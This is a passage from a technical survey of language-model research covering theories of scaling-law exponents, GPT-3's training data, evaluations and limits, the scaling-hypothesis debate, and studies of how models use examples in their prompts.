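Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these assumptions, with 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly and at about the predicted rates. In real language models, they found that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but the loss on most tokens fell gradually. Henighan and colleagues had seen smooth curves even for single images. The theory can account for this if most predictions draw on many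 skills at once, but that makes it harder to refute. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete.

They also looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well, and grouped those for which a change in the parameters would affect the loss in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The scaling of the Pythia models implied that group size should fall with rank to the power −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with quite different values.

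The relation between the exponents is a sharper test of the theory, and the measured values don't fit it. Given Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory gets the exponent for model size right but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

#### Redundancy in the data

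Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, start from kernel regression, a classical method that fits a function as a weighted sum of fixed features. Data varies more in some directions of feature space than in others. Suppose that the variance along the i-th strongest direction falls as i^−β. (Their paper states this assumption with 1/β in place of β, but their result needs β.) If the variance falls slowly, which they call high redundancy, many weak directions matter and each takes data to learn. A fit that ignores the weak directions makes systematic errors, and one that includes them picks up noise. At the best compromise, the avoidable error falls with the number of examples n as

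n^(−2s / (2s + 1/β))

where s measures how smooth the target function is. With s = 0.5 and β = 2 the exponent is 0.67, and Bi and Calhoun recovered a slope close to this on artificial data. They argue that the result carries over to transformers, but only under further assumptions about how a network's features change during training. They tested it on no real text. Different choices of s and β can produce any exponent between zero and one, so the formula predicts nothing about a language model until somebody measures both.

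#### Predicting the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did make such a prediction for the data exponent. Their theory uses two properties of a text. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^−β (a different β from Bi and Calhoun's). The second is how fast the next token becomes more predictable with more context. Given n previous tokens, the next token's entropy exceeds the limit it approaches as n grows by an amount proportional to n^−γ.

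A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about D^−½, which hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance where n^−β equals D^−½, which is n = D^(1/2β). If it quickly learns to use everything within that range, what remains is the loss from not seeing further:

L − floor ∝ D^(−γ/2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, and in a set of Wikipedia articles:

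| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

For TinyStories, the theory predicts that ten times the data should extend the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the avoidable loss by 35%. The team then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes, and the slopes matched the predictions within the margins of error. In a more detailed test of the theory, the loss curves for different context lengths, which look quite different, nearly overlapped after rescaling by the two measured exponents.

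This is the strongest test that any of these theories has passed on language, because the formula contains no constant adjusted to fit the scaling curve. The formula still depends partly on trained models, since the team had to estimate γ from the models' losses, though several architectures gave consistent values. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. It is unknown whether the same mechanism governs models that train on trillions of tokens.

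#### A universal exponent?

All of these theories derive the exponent from the structure of the data, and most assume that the data contains a power law. An experiment in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. Small transformers learned to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, yet the loss followed one, which fitted much better than an exponential curve.

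A rival explanation involves the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model must raise its score far above the others. The gradient that drives learning shrinks as the gap grows, and progress slows along a power law. In the toy models of *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), the loss fell with an exponent of one third whenever a softmax had to learn such peaked probabilities. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the later part of language-model training also has an exponent near one third, close to the 0.28 that the DeepMind researchers found in 2022.

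If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, text with different statistics can make the loss curve steeper, whereas if the exponent is universal, better text can lower the curve but not change its slope. *Neural Scaling Universality* allows that each account may hold in its own regime, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) leaves open how much the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. Training large models on texts with measurably different correlations would help to distinguish these possibilities.

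## GPT-3 and few-shot learning, 2020

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models would be better at in-context learning, or picking up a task from the prompt. GPT-2 had been poor at this, answering only 4% of factual questions correctly and translating badly. But loss was falling smoothly with scale, and they thought in-context learning might also improve as models grew, because it depends on many skills that a model has to store in its parameters.

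### Eight models and their training data

To isolate the effect of size, the team trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. All used GPT-2's design, except that in every other layer a token could attend only to nearby tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million |
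| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million |

The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest model in the series. It was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,400 for the smallest, following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to train large models briefly. Its loss stayed close to the power law, extending the trend by two orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight deviation. On the 1989 newspaper articles, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, down from GPT-2's 35.8.

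Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, which held nearly a trillion words of very uneven quality. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pages from WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from unfiltered web pages. It gave each page a score between 0 and 1, and they kept the page with probability (2 − score)^−9. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one with 0.5 had 2.6%, and one with 0 had 0.2%, so a little unusual text still got through. Filtering and removing near-duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then added four smaller collections:

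| Source | Share of training text | Size in tokens | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The team did not sample GPT-3's training datasets in proportion to their size. WebText2 supplied 22% of the training text, but proportional sampling would have reduced its share to 4%. The team accepted some overfitting on the repeated sources in exchange for higher-quality text. About 93% of the words were English. Other languages were not filtered out, although OpenAI had done this for GPT-2.

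### How the tests worked

Each few-shot prompt contained K solved examples, drawn at random from the task's training set and separated by line breaks, followed by the new question. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a task had a separate development set, the team tried several values of K on it and used the best one for the final test, so those scores depended partly on labelled examples outside the prompt.

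In multiple-choice tests, GPT-3 did not write an answer. The program usually picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token, but this method favours common words. On three sets of exam questions, Brown and colleagues got better results with the ratio

P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

Suppose the model gives "water" a probability of 0.02 and "nitrogen" 0.01 after a question about the air, but 0.001 and 0.0001 after the word "Answer:" alone. The question makes "water" 20 times more likely and "nitrogen" 100 times more likely, so "nitrogen" is the chosen answer.

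For yes-or-no tasks, the team used meaningful labels such as "True" and "False" and scored them the same way. When GPT-3 had to write out its answer, the program kept the four highest-scoring partial answers at each step instead of drawing tokens at random.

### Scores with and without examples

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where the measure is BLEU. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and TriviaQA consists of quiz questions.

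| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best other system in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0, with document search |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5, with document search |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
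| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| SuperGLUE average | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |

These scores are now out of date. In March 2021, Stanford University's AI Index (2021) reported that several systems had already reached human level on SuperGLUE.

GPT-3 did better on LAMBADA when given several examples with a blank at the end, from which it could infer that exactly one word was missing. GPT-2 had needed a filter to do well on this benchmark. A single example gave worse results than none, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern.

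On TriviaQA, GPT-3 without any examples beat the best fine-tuned model that could not look anything up, which scored 60.5%. With 64 examples, it also beat a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents. It was well behind fine-tuned models on Natural Questions, where questions often ask for fine details from Wikipedia.

One example raised GPT-3's average translation score across six language directions from 22 to 30 BLEU, and 64 examples raised it to 34. GPT-3 translated much better into English than out of it. It was especially weak at translating into Romanian, and Brown and colleagues suspected the tokenizer, which OpenAI had built for GPT-2's almost entirely English text. They also doubted that the French-to-English result GPT-3 beat was the state of the art.

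On SuperGLUE, the few-shot prompts had 32 examples per task. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the official test set, slightly ahead of the 69.0 scored by BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. GPT-3's scores varied widely across the eight tasks. It scored 92% at choosing the cause or effect of an event, close to the record, but did no better than chance on another task.

### Arithmetic, scrambled words and invented words

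A model may have seen questions similar to those in standard tests on the web, so Brown and colleagues also devised tasks that were unlikely to be in the training text. For each type of arithmetic problem, they asked 2,000 random questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Addition | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
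| 3 digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| 4 digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |

Few-shot accuracy fell to between 9% and 10% with five-digit numbers. GPT-3 also got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Memorised answers cannot explain these results, because the team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one. Yet GPT-3 had clearly not learned a method that works for numbers of any length. The tokenizer may be part of the cause, because it splits long numbers into irregular chunks. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, reported in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that putting commas into the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition.

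The tokenizer also makes spelling puzzles hard, since the model reads chunks of words instead of letters. The team took 10,000 common words, altered them in five ways and asked for the originals, with 100 examples in the few-shot prompts:

| Change | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Inner letters scrambled, two kept at each end | opoepnnt | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
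| Letters rotated | lyinevitab | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Inner letters scrambled, one kept at each end | criroptuon | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could solve hardly any of these puzzles without examples. Its steep improvement with examples suggests that it worked out the task from the prompt, although the team could not rule out that the training text contained such puzzles.

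The GPT-3 team also tested whether the model could use a word after seeing it defined once. The prompt began with a definition of "whatpu", a small furry animal, and an example sentence about "these very cute whatpus". GPT-3 was then given definitions of five more invented words and wrote a sensible sentence for each. Given a definition of "screeg" as a verb meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced the past tense "screeghed", though in the slightly awkward phrase "screeghed at each other". The team generated the outputs in one sitting and kept all of them, but five sentences are too few to measure how reliably GPT-3 can use new words.

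### News articles

To test longer writing, the team gave the models three news articles and the title and subtitle of a fourth, then had them write the fourth article. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's output, mixed with real articles from the same website. For each article, they could say that a person had probably written it, that a machine probably had, or that they did not know.

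Leaving out the "don't know" answers, people correctly judged whether a person or a model wrote an article 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. They recognised deliberately bad articles 86% of the time, so they were paying attention. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52% in a second experiment with articles of about 500 words. Only 12% of the answers about its most convincing article, on a split in the United Methodist Church, were right.

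The test measured plausibility rather than accuracy. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the titles and made up the details, and participants were not allowed to look anything up.

### Did larger models gain more from examples?

Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning in context. The table shows the change from zero-shot to few-shot accuracy at three sizes. SAT analogies are questions from an American college entrance exam in which test-takers choose the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair.

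| Test | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| SuperGLUE | 40.6 → 50.2 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.6 → 1.7 | 7.8 → 21.0 | 14.6 → 29.9 |
| SAT analogies | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 → 2.0 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 76.9 → 100 |

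The gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores is widest at 175 billion parameters in four of the six rows. It had to shrink in two-digit addition because the few-shot score had reached 100%. It shrank on TriviaQA because the zero-shot score rose by more than 22 points between the two largest models.

If the gap in percentage points between scores with and without examples widens as models grow, that is weaker evidence than it seems that larger models use examples better. When a model can hardly do a task, even a large relative improvement adds few points. On Natural Questions, examples multiplied the smallest model's score by 2.7 and the largest model's by 2.0, so the relative benefit was smaller for the largest model.

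The SuperGLUE gap is also partly an artefact. Without examples, every model scored 0% on the WiC task, where guessing would give 50%, presumably because the outputs were not in the format the scoring program required. Counting those zeros as 50% would cut GPT-3's gap from 15 points to about 9, but the gap would still grow with model size, starting from about 3 points for the smallest model.

LAMBADA provides better evidence, since the same kind of prompt lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points and raised the largest model's by 10. A low starting score cannot explain why the effect changed from negative to positive. In the test with inserted symbols, few-shot accuracy also rose with size, from 0.1% for the smallest model to 27% at 13 billion parameters and 67% at 175 billion. Larger models seem to use examples better, but how much better depends on the test and on how one measures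 the benefit. These scores do not show whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it already knew, and Brown and colleagues left that question open.

### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3 was worst at comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, the task is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4% right with 32 examples in the prompt, and none of the other prompt wordings the team tried worked well.

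Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On ANLI, a collection of such questions chosen to be hard for language models, random guessing scores 33%. The smaller models scored about the same, while GPT-3 with 50 examples scored 37%, 34% and 40% in the three rounds. The best fine-tuned system scored 48% in the third round. GPT-3 scored 69% on RTE, an easier version of the task with only two possible answers, but even there only the largest model was clearly above chance.

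GPT-3's reading comprehension scores varied widely. On CoQA, it reached 85 F1, within a few points of people and far above GPT-2's 55. On high-school English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90% for the best fine-tuned system, and examples in the prompt raised its score by only 1.3 points. It also trailed the best fine-tuned systems on QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher about a text, with 44 F1 against 74, and on DROP, where many answers require counting or arithmetic on a passage, with 37 against 89.

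Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have failed on WiC and ANLI because it processes text from left to right, so it cannot take the second sentence into account when processing the first. Models such as BERT use the context on both sides of a word. The team trained no such model at GPT-3's scale, so they could not test the idea.

In longer texts, GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted itself and sometimes inserted unrelated sentences. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, despite good scores on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about objects. It also reproduced biases in its training text.

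Brown and colleagues thought some of these problems came from pretraining itself. The loss gives every token equal weight, so predicting a routine word counts as much as predicting the one that makes an answer correct. GPT-3 had learned only from text, with no experience of the physical world, and from far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. The researchers expected pure prediction to reach its limits at some point. They proposed learning the training objective from people, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text.

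### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3's training data included so much web text that some test questions were bound to be in it. Before training, the team searched the data for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and removed it along with 200 characters around it. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered the bug only after training, when retraining would have cost too much.

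Instead, they measured the damage. For each test, they flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training data, usually 8 to 13 words long, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining "clean" questions. In a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged, but the scores mostly barely moved:

| Test | Flagged | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
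| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| German to English | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd schemas | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |

The large decrease on DROP is probably a false alarm, because every match the team inspected contained only the passage, which GPT-3 gets in the prompt anyway, and never the questions or answers. The German matches were news texts in one language, without translations.

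GPT-3's results on PIQA and the Winograd schemas are more doubtful. The training data contained 132 of the 273 schemas, although in a different format from the test. When PIQA questions flagged as possibly in the training data were removed, GPT-3 scored no higher than the previous record of 79.4%, so its own record is unreliable. However, the score of a model 25 times smaller fell by a similar amount, even though that model could memorise much less. The flagged questions may therefore just have been easier. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk, and left out several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

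This method could miss the effect of memorisation if the clean questions were easier than the flagged ones, but the difference in difficulty is unlikely to have cancelled out that effect on dozens of tests. Leaked questions probably raised a few scores by two or three points. They cannot account for the main results, especially those on arithmetic and unscrambling words.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

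Branwen drew a much bolder conclusion from GPT-3 than its makers did. His scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict that data well.

Branwen supported this with an argument about what a model still has to learn as its loss falls, using rough figures in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, spelling to 3 or 4, and word associations to below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, each gain is smaller and takes more understanding. Knowing that Janelle is "she" and not "he" lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that somebody is dead lowers it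 by far less. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits and thought a model could close the remaining gap only by learning to reason about causes, everyday physics and other people's intentions.

Brown and colleagues saw it as a defect that the most important tokens barely affect the loss. Branwen replied, in effect, that a large enough model will have learned everything else, so it can only improve further by predicting those tokens better.

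A model could also lower its loss by memorising, but Branwen argued that this is more efficient only at first. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but the web contains too many sums to store, so the general method eventually becomes more efficient. GPT-3's arithmetic is consistent with this, though its failures on long numbers show that the shift from memorising to a general method was far from complete.

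Branwen had long found this kind of argument unconvincing because it leaves open how much scale is enough. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might have to be impossibly large. He had expected returns to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters. He changed his mind because GPT-3 was larger than that, was still close to the curve and had cost only about $5 million in compute.

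Branwen mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was roughly a quarter, and the two models were also tested on different texts. The mistake does little to weaken his argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss. His estimate that matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is much less reliable. He had no measurement of how well people predict such text, and he himself called the extrapolation irresponsible.

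Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Experience Grounds Language* that a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this and replied with GPT-3's results. Going from the previous record holder's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion takes about 3.4 doublings, which would add 5 points at 1.5 points each. GPT-3 gained 8 points without examples and 18 with them. Size was not the only reason for the gain, since a 2.7-billion-parameter model also beat the old record when given examples.

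Other critics thought that general intelligence would need new algorithms. Branwen attributed a version of this view to DeepMind, which he believed was trying to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time and then enlarge each part. He also described researchers who dismissed GPT-3 as imitation, as an environmental disaster or as something that fine-tuning could match. These are his summaries, written to ridicule his opponents, who would have put their case better.

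The prediction of diminishing returns has proved the least accurate. Larger training runs kept producing better models, and Raschka titled a 2026 article *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Branwen was wrong to think that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race and that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling. Within two years, Google had trained PaLM, which is about three times as large as GPT-3. Branwen also asked in 2020 whether people would soon be discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text and combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. He answered "Roughly, yes" in a note added in October 2025.

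That outcome also supports Brown and colleagues, who had expected prediction to need help from other methods. Developers now routinely follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so the strongest form of the scaling hypothesis, that prediction alone is enough, remains untested. The hypothesis also included no prediction of which abilities would appear at which size. Branwen expected the next thousandfold increase in compute to cut the loss by about 30%, but he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he didn't know what a model would gain from that.

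## What a model learns from examples in its prompt, 2021–2026

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompts or recognised tasks from its pretraining. Researchers took up the question in 2021, when they noticed that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on details that should hardly matter, such as the order of the examples.

### Unstable scores

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four excerpts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and had it label others. They tried ten sets of four examples, each in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy, and the scores remained unstable with every wording they tried and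 with 16 examples. On a test with 14 topics to choose from, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation across prompts. The second task is to decide whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

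| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

The largest model's accuracy was steady across example orders on film reviews but not on the other task. The small deviations in the last column come from models that scored near chance. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models had a correlation of only 0.05.

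Most bad prompts led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases in GPT-3, which favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in web text. After three positive reviews and then one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When it completed facts after four examples, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though a repeat was correct only a quarter of the time. On the topic test, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally common.

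#### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy measures the bias of a particular prompt and divides it out. After two labelled reviews, they put "N/A" where the new review should be. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". For each real review, the program then computes

score(label) = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

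Suppose that, for a lukewarm review, GPT-3 assigns a probability of 58% to "Positive" and 42% to "Negative". Calibration divides these by 0.618 and 0.382, giving scores of 0.94 and 1.10, which changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Brown and colleagues had used a similar ratio on exam questions, but their denominator did not depend on the examples in the prompt.

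Calibration raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, but Lu and colleagues still found large differences between example orders after applying it. It can also go wrong on pairs of sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" replaces both a question and its answer, the model may treat the two as matching, so the input is no longer neutral.

Lu and colleagues had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs, then chose the orders of the prompt examples that made its predicted labels most evenly distributed across those inputs. This raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, close to the 86.1% that the best orders in hindsight would have given. The method makes sense only if the labels are about equally common.

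The order of the examples probably matters partly because a GPT-style model can process each example using only the ones before it. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, found that such models are more sensitive to order than prefix language models, in which all the tokens of the prompt can attend to one another.

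Later training has not removed the biases from small models. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on natural language inference. When the prompt contained one example, the label of that example significantly changed the accuracy of most models.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

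If a model learned to judge film reviews during pretraining, the examples in its prompt may help only by showing which task the user wants and how to write the answer. Alternatively, the model may learn from the examples how inputs and labels are connected. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers kept the examples but broke the link between their inputs and labels.

#### Random labels

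In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with labels drawn at random from the same set. They tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. They scored each model by the probability of the label given the input (the direct method) and by the probability of the input given the label (the channel method).

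Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still did better than prompts without examples. Other changes did more damage:

| Change to the examples | Usual drop in score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | 0–5 points |
| Sentences from unrelated text in place of the inputs | 3–16 points |
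| Random English words as labels, direct method | 5–16 points |

Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This fits the view that models use examples to recognise a task. It would also explain why scores hardly rose with more than eight examples, since a few are enough to show a format but not to determine a rule.

There were exceptions to the average. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. With the direct method, several models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. Wrong labels could not make these results much worse, so including them makes labels look less important than they are.

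#### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels are sometimes correct, so they only partly contradict what a model already knows. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked negative. They scored answers against the correct labels. A model that relies on its existing knowledge should score as before, while one that follows the prompt should fall below 50%.

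When the labels in the prompt were reversed, small models' accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels, and a PaLM model without instruction tuning fell to 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than about 50%. Min and colleagues had tested nothing larger than GPT-3, which helps explain why the two studies' results differ.

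Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, the easier of the inference tests given to GPT-3, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. The three PaLM models differ only in size, so they are better evidence for an effect of scale than text-davinci-002. OpenAI did not publish that model's size and had trained it further after pretraining.

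In the most artificial test, each example was a list of 16 random numbers, labelled by whether it lay above or below a hidden threshold, and the models could not have learned that particular rule from web pages. The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for code, beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller versions beat it by at most 9.

Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at using new labels and less likely to follow wrong ones. The smallest model improved by 9.6 points with "foo" and "bar" as labels, and none of the tuned models fell below chance when the labels were reversed. The effect probably depends on the type of tuning, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and did follow reversed labels.

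*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) provides further evidence that labels matter. Across 100 random sets of examples, reversing the labels usually made predictions significantly worse if the model had beaten guessing with the original labels.

Models seem to start from what they already know, and the larger ones can also infer a new rule from the examples, even one that contradicts that knowledge. Task recognition alone does not explain how models can classify with meaningless labels or unfamiliar numbers. But random labels should have ruined their scores if they relied only on the examples.

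### Prompts with thousands of examples

GPT-3 could fit at most about 100 examples into its prompt, but later models can fit far more. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models of about 7 billion parameters with up to about 2,000 examples in the prompt. On five datasets, the models had to sort short questions or requests into between 6 and 151 categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with an extended context by 36.8 points on average.

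Ten examples cannot cover all 151 categories, so part of this gain may come from seeing examples of the rest. But the program restricted answers to valid labels, so the gain did not come only from learning the label names. Two much larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, ran without this restriction. Their accuracy levelled off early, and some of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels.

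With long prompts, results also depended less on the order and choice of examples. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. On a set of bank customers' queries, choosing the examples most similar to each new query helped by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500. However, grouping the examples by label sharply reduced performance, by 25.7 points for one model with 1,169 examples.

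Bertsch and colleagues suspected that the models were retrieving relevant examples rather than combining all of them into one rule. To test this, they blocked attention between distant examples but let the new input attend to all of them, and accuracy hardly changed. On these tasks, then, a long prompt seems to help largely by giving the model more examples to retrieve from. The model still has to identify the relevant ones, which it can do with knowledge from pretraining.

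Fine-tuning a model on a few examples usually worked less well than putting the same examples in its prompt. With far more examples than fit into a prompt, fine-tuning all the parameters gave the best results on most datasets.

The benefit of long prompts depends on the task and the model. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on 9 of 10 datasets that included images. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), more examples steadily helped Gemini on tasks that depend on knowledge but not on those that need more reasoning. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that when models made predictions from tables of data, going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by only 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by 4.7%. A model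 with extra pretraining for such prompts gained over 15%, so the examples contained enough information for larger gains.

In chain-of-thought prompting, each example spells out the steps to its answer. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding more of these examples made reasoning scores vary more with their order.

### Recognition as Bayesian inference

These experiments show what models do with examples, but not how. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a mechanism for recognising a task. Documents tend to keep to a theme. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such text better if it infers the hidden theme, or concept, from the first sentences. The same skill would help with this prompt:

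```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

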